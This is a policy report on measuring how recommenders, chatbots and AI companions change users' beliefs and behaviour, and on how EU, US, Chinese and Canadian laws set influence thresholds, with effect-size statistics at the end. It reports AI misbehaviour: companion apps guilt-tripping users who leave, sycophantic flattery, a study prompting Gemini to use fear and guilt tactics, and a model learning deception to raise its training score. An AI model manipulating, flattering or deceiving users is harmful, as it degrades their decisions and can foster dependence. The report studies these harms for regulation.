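# Defining and detecting AI systems that substantially influence human psychology

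## What it means for an AI system to change its users

AI systems can change their users' beliefs, feelings and behaviour. Some are designed to, such as tutoring programs, while others do so because they are pleasant to talk to or hard to stop using. An influence threshold is a rule that imposes special duties once a system's effect on its users reaches a stated level. Legislators and AI companies increasingly want such rules, but nobody has settled how to measure the effect or what level should trigger the duties.

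This report covers three kinds of system. A recommender chooses and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees. A chatbot converses in ordinary language. A companion is a chatbot built or used for an ongoing personal relationship.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it has more than a billion active users (AFP, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), and one US adult in ten turns to chatbots for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Deaths such as his prompted legislators to act, and in 2026 legislators in 37 US states introduced about 126 chatbot bills (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*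 (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged chatbot harms by September 2026.

### How each kind of system acts on a person

A recommender can change its users without writing any text. It typically estimates how likely a person is to click on, watch or buy each item it could show, and puts the likeliest near the top. The effect comes from thousands of these choices, each of which matters little. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes how many design decisions, each lawful, can together shape what a population sees and prefers, in a way that is hard to trace to one company or one violation. The argument is mostly conceptual, but it explains why a recommender can matter even if no single post on it does harm.

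A chatbot influences users through what it says and how it says it. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher et al., 2026) breaks this process into steps. The user takes in a reply's content, tone and apparent certainty, and interprets them according to their existing beliefs and mood. The reply's fluency, apparent authority and personal detail then affect how much weight the user gives it. The user draws on the reply in their own reasoning, and the experience affects how readily they defer to the system next time. Advertisements have some of these effects too, but a chatbot can adjust its approach to each answer the user gives. A long conversation can also change a person in steps too small to notice, according to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024).

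AI companions change their users partly through the relationship, which takes months to build. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. People who had come mainly for companionship later used them more intensively. Of the 331 who were still using chatbots, 173 had described some form of companionship in the first survey, and 217 did in the second.

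The way a chatbot is marketed is a poor guide to whether people use it as a companion. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites a British survey which found that ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, was the favourite among teenagers who used AI companions. It also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support chose a product sold for companionship. The definition above includes the words "or used" because a rule that covered only products sold as companions would miss most use of AI for companionship.

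### Persuasion, manipulation and related terms

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. A dentist who shows a patient an X-ray and explains why a tooth needs filling is persuading. Manipulation is unfair persuasion, which bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement instead of informing it. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise, which informs the client's judgement, but also shames the client about their body, which bypasses it. Because both can occur in one conversation, manipulation is harder to identify in a transcript than to define.

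When a user says goodbye, some companion apps respond with an appeal to guilt or a hint of what the user will miss. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit that found these tactics in five of six major apps.

Many accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to intend it, which is hard to check in a language model. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt a definition for AI that doesn't require intent, either from the system or from the company that built it. Under their definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

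A user is emotionally dependent on an AI system if they rely on it to meet emotional needs and this reliance is hard for them to reduce or displaces other relationships. For example, a user might stop phoning friends because a companion chatbot is always available, and grieve when an update changes its personality.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or works against their interests. If a user describes a quarrel and assumes the other person meant harm, a sycophantic chatbot confirms the suspicion and recommends a confrontation. Economides and colleagues contrast this with a better reply, which takes the feeling seriously and leaves other explanations open. JCOTS traces sycophancy partly to training methods that use people's feedback on a model's answers.

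Engagement optimisation means training or tuning a system to raise clicks, time spent, return visits or approval ratings. A familiar example is a video app that automatically plays the next clip because this keeps people watching. Another may be a chatbot that ends every answer with a teaser for the next one.

Engagement optimisation is a practice of developers, sycophancy is a tendency of the model, and dependence is a condition of the user. Tuning for approval may well produce flattery, which may in turn produce dependence. But JCOTS found little evidence so far that would establish such causal links across a whole population, so findings about a design feature do not yet show how it affects users.

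### Why influence is no fault in itself

Some AI systems are meant to change their users. A maths tutor should change what its pupils believe about fractions, and a stop-smoking app should change behaviour. El-Sayed and colleagues note wide demand for this kind of persuasion from people who accept it willingly, for instance in educational coaching and weight management. Economides and colleagues compare chatbots with therapists, teachers and advisers. People expect these professionals to influence others, and their professions judge them on whether they do it competently.

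A threshold based only on the size of an effect would apply to the best stop-smoking app first. Whether that is acceptable depends on what duty the threshold triggers. It would be reasonable to require the app's maker to test it and publish the results, much as the makers of effective medicines must run trials, but absurd to require the maker to make the app less effective.

Judging influence by its means instead of its size is still difficult, because fair means can lead to bad outcomes. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a hypothetical person who is persuaded by sound arguments to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation can also fail and leave its target unchanged. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) count even a failed attempt as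 a harm, because its aim is to subvert a person's reasoning. Someone who cares only about consequences would disagree and set a different threshold.

### Ability, tendency and outcome

A test of an AI system can examine what the system is able to do, what it tends to do, or what happens to its users. Ability is what the system can produce when someone tries to elicit it, for example by asking for a message that will frighten the reader into buying insurance. Tendency, or propensity, is how often a behaviour appears in the system's replies under given conditions, and tests under the conditions closest to ordinary use are the most informative. The outcome for users is how much the behaviour changes the people exposed to it, which researchers call efficacy.

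Results on one of these do not carry over to the others. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics with some participants. With others, they gave it only the hidden goal of persuading them and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it did not.

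The 30.3% figure shows ability. The 8.8% figure is some evidence of tendency, but weaker than it seems, because models don't usually have a hidden goal. In the policy experiments, outcomes did not differ significantly between the two versions, though both influenced people more than printed arguments did. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief. In finance and health, the manipulative instructions did make a difference on some measures, so the tactics can have an effect. Still, predicting changes in belief from the number of tactics would often have given the wrong answer.

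Whether a threshold is based on a system's tactics or on changes in its users matters a good deal. Testers can count tactics in the system's replies before anyone outside the company has used it, but measuring changes in people requires studying people, usually over time.

### The randomised trial

People change whether or not they use a chatbot, and those who choose to use one differ from those who do not. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, heavier use of AI companions was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was in turn associated with lower well-being. Using the companion may have reduced the time people spent with friends, or people who were losing touch with friends may have turned to the companion. The researchers controlled for initial well-being, but they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as later chatbot use,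 so they cannot tell which came first.

A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to treatments at random. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, about a third of the participants read arguments on flip cards and the rest talked to one of two versions of the model. Random assignment made the groups alike on average in age, mood, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody measured. Some imbalance always remains, but it shrinks as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone would plausibly produce. If the groups differ by more than that at the end, the difference in treatment is the likely cause. This conclusion applies to the treatments, people and length of time studied, and applying it more widely requires further argument. Ethics also limits the method, since Akbulut and colleagues could not set out to cause serious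 harm. They instead measured small stand-ins for it, such as whether a participant would give up part of a bonus of about three dollars.

### Five choices in every threshold

Any influence threshold must specify the outcome, the comparison, the minimum size of the change, the population, and the time period. If a rule omits one of these, whoever runs the test has to choose it.

A user's beliefs, feelings and actions do not always change together. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, talking to the model made people more willing to sign a petition but had no significant effect on whether they donated money. In the health experiments, it shifted opinions about supplements but had no significant effect on either action measured. A threshold based on behaviour would therefore have missed the health case, which a threshold based on beliefs would have caught.

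Whether an AI system appears to change its users can depend on what it is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The trial was small, but a regulator who compared the companion with no activity might have drawn the opposite conclusion about the same users. The same problem arose in health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, where the model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing views less often than flip cards did. The cards were presented as reviews from a focus group and may have been persuasive themselves.

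How large a change must be to count depends partly on the harm it does and partly on how many people it affects. A study of ten thousand people can detect differences too small to matter to any of them, but a system with a billion users that changes one in a thousand changes a million people. A threshold can therefore apply to the effect on each person or to the total across a population, and a widely used recommender could fall below a per-person threshold while far exceeding a population-wide one.

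If an AI companion slightly cheers most of its users and badly harms a few, the average may show a benefit and hide the harm. Age is one obvious way to divide users, since one in five US adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, about twice the share among all adults, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). But age alone is not enough. NPR's list of fatal cases includes Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old whose family is suing Google over his relationship with its Gemini chatbot. Country also matters. When Akbulut and colleagues compared participants in India with those in Britain or the United States, 22 of 24 comparisons showed a significant difference, so we may learn little about users elsewhere from a test on Americans alone.

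Whether a study finds a change can depend on when it measures people. Akbulut and colleagues measured them straight after one conversation, whereas Zhang and colleagues waited a year. Effects can fade within months. JCOTS cites a study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions in which symptoms of depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three. Dependence presumably develops more slowly and would be hard to detect in the first week. Longer studies could help, but companies keep changing their products. By the time a two-year study reports its results, the chatbot it tested may differ a great deal from the one people are using.

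## How laws word the threshold

A law regulating influence can require proof that a system has changed people, that it is likely to change them, or only that it has a certain feature. Recent laws and bills use all three standards. Some include numbers, such as hours of use or counts of users, but the leading texts give no number for how much a person has to change.

### The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation

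Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a short list of practices. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To enforce Article 5(1)(a), which covers manipulation, a regulator must establish three things. The AI system must have used a certain kind of technique. The technique must have had the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behaviour must have caused significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

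Under the EU AI Act, the technique has to be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A subliminal technique works below the level of awareness, like an image that flashes by too fast to notice. A chatbot that clones a relative's voice to ask for money is deceptive. The Act does not define manipulative techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has described them as techniques that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence. This description is close to the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues.

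The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, say that the ban can cover manipulation nobody intended, even though the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. For example, a model may learn in training to deceive people because deception raises its score. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions. The Commission is similarly lenient about hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce by accident, especially if the company has warned its users and keeps the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

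"Material distortion" means that a person does something they would not otherwise have done, because the technique substantially reduced their ability to decide for themselves. A minor influence is not enough. The Commission includes interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, but the text still requires distorted behaviour. Article 5 would therefore be hard to apply to cases like the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which changed people's opinions but not their actions.

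"Would not otherwise have done" calls for a comparison with what would have happened without the technique. A randomised trial estimates that difference, but regulators do not have to run one. The Commission borrows from EU consumer law, under which an authority need only show that a practice is likely to affect the decisions of an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The guidelines add that this is not a statistical test, so no authority has to prove that a given percentage of consumers changed their behaviour. Judges may estimate the typical reaction themselves, with behavioural research as one aid. For AI systems, the relevant person is the average member of the group the system targets. If the system tailors its messages to each user, the authority can look at its effect on a particular individual instead.

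This makes the ban easier to enforce but its scope harder to predict. A company that ran a careful trial and found that its chatbot changed the decisions of 3% of users would still not know whether it had broken the law.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a "specific social or economic situation". It does not require any particular technique. It also omits Article 5(1)(a)'s clause about impaired decisions, though the Commission interprets "material distortion" the same way in both provisions. The Commission's examples include a toy that gives children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, and a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

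The vulnerabilities listed in Article 5(1)(b) do not include loneliness or grief. The Commission interprets a "specific" social or economic situation as membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty, rather than a personal circumstance. An AI companion that exploited a lonely widower would therefore fall under Article 5(1)(b) only if he was also vulnerable for a listed reason, such as his age. Otherwise a regulator would have to use Article 5(1)(a) and prove a manipulative technique.

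### Significant harm and causation

The Act does not define "significant harm" either. The Commission asks authorities to consider the harm's severity, context and cumulative effects, how many people it affects and how intensely, how vulnerable those people are, and whether the harm lasts or can be reversed. Deaths, serious injuries and encouragement to self-harm qualify as significant, while bruises and temporary discomfort are usually too minor.

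That leaves a lot of room in between, particularly for psychological harm. The Commission concedes that such harm is harder to measure, since it can build up unnoticed, and leaves its severity to case-by-case assessment. Its example of a harmful companion is an extreme case, an app whose human-like cues make users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. It is unclear from this example whether dependence alone would count. The threshold is probably lower for children, because the Commission lists lost sleep, poor marks and social difficulties among the severe consequences of the addictive game.

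A large number of victims makes a harm more significant, but the guidelines also require the effect on each individual to be material. So a recommender that made a hundred million people very slightly more anxious would probably not be banned. The guidelines mention systemic and indirect effects, but only as something to consider alongside individual harm.

The EU AI Act's Recital 29, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, expressly includes harms that accumulate over time among those that can qualify. The Commission adds that, for addiction-like behaviour, it does not matter when the harm would appear, as long as it is reasonably likely.

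A regulator must also show a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. The Commission asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent it. In one of its examples, a well-being chatbot urges users to exercise hard without rest or water, and one of them has a heart attack. The causal chain is short, and the ban would apply even though the company meant the chatbot to keep people healthy.

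With AI companions, the causal chain from the system to the harm is long. Harm doesn't count if it comes from outside the system and the company could not foresee or control it. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life. If a companion's user withdraws from friends and then becomes depressed, the company can argue that the withdrawal began before they started using the companion, and usage records alone will rarely disprove this.

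The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that Article 5's threshold of significant harm is high and partly subjective, and contrasts it with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions that have a "significant effect" on a person. Profiling voters for political messages could affect them significantly without causing significant harm, so a threshold based on effect covers cases that one based on harm would miss. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) argues that Article 5 is of limited use against AI companions because nobody has defined the banned practices precisely enough. Law students at Sciences Po produced it with BEUC, the European consumer organisation, after testing Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI.

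A high threshold makes sense for a ban. Recital 29 of the EU AI Act exempts lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, and it protects ordinary advertising. A lower threshold might have banned a good therapist's software along with a harmful AI companion. The problem with a high threshold is what happens to systems that fall below it.

### Systems that fall below the ban

The AI Act bans some AI practices and classes other systems as "high-risk", which means companies may sell them only if they meet requirements meant to control the risk. In its first annual review of both lists, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission considered whether self-help therapy chatbots should count as high-risk. One member state and some respondents to a public consultation had raised the question.

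In its answer, the Commission divides these chatbots by purpose and function. A chatbot marketed as addressing a specific mental health condition is probably a medical device and has to meet strict rules. The most harmful of the others may fall under Article 5. Most of the rest fit none of the high-risk categories, unless they are also designed to recognise emotions. The Act still requires their makers to tell users they are talking to a machine, and the Commission thinks this may reduce some of the risk. It decided to monitor the chatbots and collect more evidence before changing anything.

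When a law's threshold depends on a product's stated purpose rather than its influence, two chatbots could have the same effect on a depressed user and face very different duties because one company calls its product a treatment and the other calls it a well-being tool.

The review treats companions and addictive design in much the same way. The Commission considers the worst cases already illegal, and thinks that other EU laws cover some of the others and that the rest need monitoring. Most member states saw no reason to change the bans yet. They had a fair argument, since the enforcement rules for Article 5 were not due to apply until August 2026 and no authority had cases to learn from.

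The Commission also searched 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in an OECD database. The database draws largely on news reports, which would cover a suicide but not a teenager who gradually stops seeing friends, so it will tend to capture sudden harms better than slow ones. The only gap the Commission identified concerned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. Later in 2026, the EU amended the Act, adding two prohibitions and postponing the high-risk rules, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

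### Emotional dependence in the EU KIDS Act

In May 2026 the EU still had no legal framework specifically for AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service noted. On 17 September the European Commission proposed one for minors in its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which would protect children from risky digital services and AI systems. The proposal needs the approval of the Parliament and the member states.

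Article 14 of the proposal would require makers of companions and general chatbots that minors can access to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Article 5 of the AI Act requires a regulator to prove a manipulative technique, a distorted decision and harm, but Article 14 would require no proof of technique, distortion or any harm beyond the dependence. Dependence would only have to be likely, so the regulator would not have to show that any child had already become dependent.

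The remaining term is "dependencies". Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child that it missed them, and invites them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. No single message is alarming, but over months the messages may lead the child to rely on the companion instead of people. Yet a child can confide in a chatbot every day without obvious harm. Roeingh places the grey area where the chatbot acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable, or draws the child away from other people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, so "likely" has to mean likely for a particular person.

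A regulator could make the word more precise by checking whether children find it hard to cut down on using the chatbot or whether it displaces their other relationships, the two signs of emotional dependence defined earlier. Both signs are observable, at least in principle, but the regulator would still have to judge how many children must show them and how strongly.

Article 14 also contains a rule that needs no such judgement. By default, a chatbot may not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. The Commission reasons that memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. But memory can also protect a child. If a 14-year-old mentions suicide on Monday, a chatbot without access to that conversation on Tuesday may misinterpret the next message. The proposal therefore allows reuse where safety requires it. To use this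 exception, companies would presumably have to keep the conversations or some record of them, so in practice the rule may limit how chatbots use stored information more than whether companies store it.

Companies must assess the risks before deployment and monitor them afterwards, although the smallest firms are exempt from the monitoring. The exemption is odd because dependence takes time to develop and a small firm can run a very absorbing companion. Roeingh points out another gap. Article 14 does not expressly address training, which often makes language models agreeable and emotionally warm.

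These duties apply unless the company has established that a user is over 18, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). An adult who declines to prove their age might therefore also get the version that remembers less.

### "Compulsive" and "excessive" use

Article 9 of the same proposal bars companies from designing or running social media and video platforms in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors". The article names several such designs, including autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, and rewards that users lose unless they return regularly. Galissaire expected the Digital Fairness Act, a separate consumer protection law that the Commission was preparing, to address many of the same practices. The Commission has also reached a preliminary finding against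 TikTok's addictive features under the existing Digital Services Act.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objects that the words "compulsive" and "excessive" assume what they need to establish. Excessive use means more use than there should be, but a law that bans designs leading to excessive use does not define how much that is. A teenager who watches chess videos for four hours a day may be wasting time or learning the game. If regulators cannot tell which, they are likely to punish products for being popular.

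Legislators can define the threshold by how use affects a person, without fixing a number of hours. The Kids Online Safety Act, a US Senate bill, defines compulsive usage as persistent and repetitive use that significantly affects major life activities such as sleeping, eating, learning or socialising. The World Health Organization similarly defines gaming disorder by loss of control over gaming, the priority gaming takes over other activities, and continued play despite bad consequences. Under these definitions, a chess enthusiast who sleeps well and sees friends would not meet the threshold, however many hours they play, but one who has tried to stop and can't would.

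This answers the objection better for "compulsive" than for "excessive", which adds little once a law has properly defined "compulsive". But a regulator who relies on such a definition needs evidence about users to show that a design is likely to produce sleeplessness or loss of control. Article 9 partly avoids this requirement by naming features, though it then matters whether those features have these effects. If autoplay turned out to add ten minutes a day and no loss of control, ITIF would have a point about autoplay.

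### State and federal tests in the United States

American legislators have concentrated on chatbots and minors, and many have preferred rules based on a system's features. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The maker of a system that does all three has modest duties: it must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and it must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person.

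In October 2026 New York adopted restrictions that ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes as farther-reaching. Companies must now block "harmful features" for users under 18, including pretending to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). Under the earlier law, a feature leads to a notice and a safety procedure, which are a small burden if the feature turns out to be harmless. A mistake about a feature's effects matters more under the new law, because the company must remove the feature for minors.

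The longest list of features is in the Addictive Design Act, a bill before Congress that Representative Becca Balint of Vermont introduced in July 2026. The bill would keep minors away from chatbots with certain features. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) lists features that include typing bubbles (the moving dots that suggest someone is writing), avatars, the use of personal information from past conversations, demands for payment or further engagement to continue a conversation, conversations of more than two hours, and the impersonation of a real person.

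A company or regulator can check a product against such a list in an afternoon, without studying any children. But the list depends on a link between features and dependence for which JCOTS found little evidence. Ordinary messaging apps also have typing bubbles, and a homework helper may have an avatar. A list can also miss harmful behavior, since a plain text chatbot that told a child nobody else understood them would pass most of it if it showed no typing bubbles and stored nothing.

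Some bills combine the approaches. A House bill from July 2026 would require developers to disable harmful features for minors and to regularly assess the risk that their products foster emotional dependence, according to the news service MLex (Whitford, 2026).

Other legislators base the threshold on what the company did. Under Washington State's House Bill 2225 of 2026, the maker of a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, such as prompting them to return for emotional support, or simulating loneliness or guilt when they try to leave. The evidence is largely the company's own records of what it tested, found and changed. A company could therefore comply even if its chatbot occasionally simulates loneliness when a child says goodnight, and could break the law without harming anyone if it never checked for such behavior.

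An early version of Senate Bill 243, California's 2025 companion chatbot law, would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards, which work on users much as slot machines do. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. The final law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

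Connecticut uses a test of foreseeable capability, which depends on what a companion could do. California's Assembly Bill 1064 of 2025 contained a strict version of such a test. It would have barred companies from offering a companion to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of things such as encouraging self-harm, discouraging the child from seeking help, or putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it could amount to a total ban on these products for minors.

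His fear was reasonable, because a determined user can get a language model to produce almost anything. If that counts as capability, hardly any chatbot would pass. The law tests ability if courts take "foreseeably" to mean that testers can elicit the behaviour somehow, but it comes close to testing propensity if they take the word to mean that the behaviour will appear in ordinary use. Neither reading requires proof that the behaviour changes anyone.

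All of these laws also have to define a companion, and sometimes that definition largely determines which chatbots the law restricts. The original text of the GUARD Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have barred minors from any chatbot that met its definition of an AI companion, roughly one designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. A Senate committee later replaced that text. The Virginia legislature's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) expresses doubt that a separate category of companions makes sense for policy. It also reports documented emotional harms in both adults and minors, which is an argument against limiting every rule to children.

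### China and Canada

China's rules on human-like AI services address dependence more directly than most Western laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China released the first public draft in December 2025. The draft forbade companies to design services with the goal of replacing users' social contacts, controlling their psychology or inducing addiction. It also required companies to estimate each user's emotional state and degree of dependence, and to step in when they detected extreme emotions or addiction. Services had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

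The draft required the company to measure dependence in individual users, which few researchers can do reliably. The company also had to observe people's feelings closely, in a country where the state can often obtain the results. A privacy advocate and someone worried about dependence might reasonably disagree about whether this is an improvement.

The draft required a security assessment in several situations, including when a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Similarly, the heaviest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. User counts are easy to establish and hard to dispute, and a threshold based on them accounts for small effects that add up across a large population. But it doesn't measure influence, so it can miss a small companion app with 20,000 devoted users.

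Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill that the government introduced in 2022, defined harm to include "physical or psychological harm to an individual". It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risk of harm from "high-impact" systems, and it would have created a criminal offence for some cases of serious harm. A witness objected that the bill did not specify how severe "psychological harm" had to be. An evening of sadness after a chatbot's tactless reply and a year of depression could both qualify, so companies could not tell from the bill where their duties began. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended.

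Courts often clarify thresholds that a law leaves vague, and defenders of such wording can cite this in its favour. In *Mustapha v. Culligan* (2008), a case about a man who found a dead fly in a bottle of water, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a mental injury must be serious and prolonged, and go beyond ordinary annoyances, anxieties and fears. But judges decide after someone has been hurt and has sued, while a company that must assess its product before release needs to know the standard by then.

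### One companion under four tests

A hypothetical AI companion remembers what its users tell it and says it missed them when they return after a day away. One of its users is a 15-year-old girl who talks to it most evenings.

Under Article 5 of the AI Act, a regulator could use the provision on age, which does not require proof of a manipulative technique. It would have to show that the companion exploits her immaturity in a way that distorts her behaviour, for example by leading her to give up evenings with friends, and that significant harm is reasonably likely to follow. This requires some evidence of the companion's effect on people. The best evidence would come from a trial in which some users got a version without the memory or the line about missing them, but the regulator could also rely on existing research and on what is known about real users.

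Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act treats the memory and the line about missing her differently. The memory would break the rule by default, unless the company reused only what safety required, and nobody would have to show that it affected her. The line about missing her simulates a relationship, so the regulator would need evidence that it is likely to create dependence, but not evidence of further harm.

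A foreseeable-capability test that used the list from California's vetoed bill might not cover remembering a user or claiming to miss one, since neither is on the list. Testers would instead pose as teenagers and try to get the companion to do something on the list, such as discouraging a child from seeking help. If they succeeded without much effort, the transcripts would be enough to show that the companion was foreseeably capable of it.

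Under the Addictive Design Act, the memory alone settles the matter, and a look at the product would prove it.

| Test | What the regulator must show | Evidence about people? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploited vulnerability, distorted behaviour, likely significant harm | Yes, at least of likely effects |
| KIDS Act proposal, Article 14 | Memory: that the chatbot reuses past conversations. Claim to miss the user: that dependence is likely | Only for the claim |
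| Foreseeable capability, as in California's vetoed bill | That the companion can foreseeably produce a listed behaviour | No, transcripts are enough |
| Addictive Design Act bill | That the chatbot has a listed feature | No |

If the user were a lonely man of 40 who had proved his age, only the AI Act would still apply. He would have none of the vulnerabilities the Act lists, so the regulator would also have to prove that the program used a manipulative or deceptive technique. The regulator might argue that a program deceives someone when it says it missed them. The company would reply that he knows he is talking to a machine.

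The four tests also give the company different incentives. It could satisfy the Addictive Design Act by switching off the memory feature for minors while still letting the product tell them it missed them, although that claim may well be the more manipulative of the two features. To be confident of satisfying Article 5, the company would have to find out how each feature affects users and then decide how much of an effect is too much.

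## How large an effect must be to count

Laws tend to call an effect "significant" when it is large enough to matter, while statisticians call a difference significant when it is larger than chance alone would usually produce. The statistical test depends partly on how many people took part in the study, so a statistically significant effect may make no practical difference to anyone, as *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* explains for medical treatments.

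If a company splits ten million users into two equal groups and gives one group a new feature, even a difference of 0.002 standard deviations between the groups would be statistically significant. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.) With 100 people in each group, the company would usually miss a difference a hundred times as large. A rule against statistically significant effects would therefore penalize companies for running large trials.

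### The same result in different units

Rejoyn is a phone app for adults with depression who already take an antidepressant. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in 2024 after a six-week randomised trial. Half the participants used Rejoyn, and half used a sham app that had a memory game but no therapy lessons. Clinicians rated participants' depression on a scale from 0 to 60. Hudgens, Purnajo and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the companies behind the app, reanalysed the results in *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial*.

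Depression scores fell by 9.07 points on average with Rejoyn and by 7.53 with the sham app, a difference of about 1.5 points. That is the effect in natural units, and it means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. To compare effects across different scales, researchers often use Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation used to calculate d usually combines those of the two groups. In the Rejoyn trial, the patients' changes in score had a standard deviation of about 8.7 points, so d was about 0.18. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But if we divide the same difference by the standard deviation of the patients' scores at the start of the trial, which was 6.0, d is 0.26. If a law set its threshold at 0.2 without specifying which standard deviation to use, Rejoyn would fall below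 it by the first calculation and above it by the second.

Another approach is to count the people who improve by a meaningful amount. Hudgens and colleagues set that amount at 8 points or more, which 50.3% of the Rejoyn group achieved, compared with 44.9% of the sham group. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, or about one extra person for every 19 users. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a risk ratio of 1.12, meaning that Rejoyn's users were 12% more likely to improve by that much. Hudgens and colleagues also report that the odds of improvement, the number who improved divided by the number who did not, were 24% higher in the Rejoyn group. A company could choose whichever of these figures suited it, although they all describe the same trial.

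The choice matters more for rare harms. If a chatbot doubled a risk from one in a million to two in a million, the risk ratio would be 2, but ten million users would suffer only ten extra cases. Raising the rate of a common problem from 20% to 22% would cause 200,000 extra cases among the same number of users, with a risk ratio of only 1.1. Percentage points can mislead in the other direction. An increase of 0.001 percentage points in suicides seems negligible, but it means 100 more deaths among ten million people. A rule about severe harms should probably require companies to report the number of extra cases along with any ratio.

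### The smallest effect of interest

Psychologists use the term "smallest effect size of interest" for the smallest difference they think matters. They should choose it before collecting data, because afterwards it is tempting to choose one that suits the result.

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out an effect of zero. If they do not, researchers often conclude that there is no effect, although their study may have been too small to detect one. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the phrase "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, nearly all of which based the conclusion on a non-significant result.

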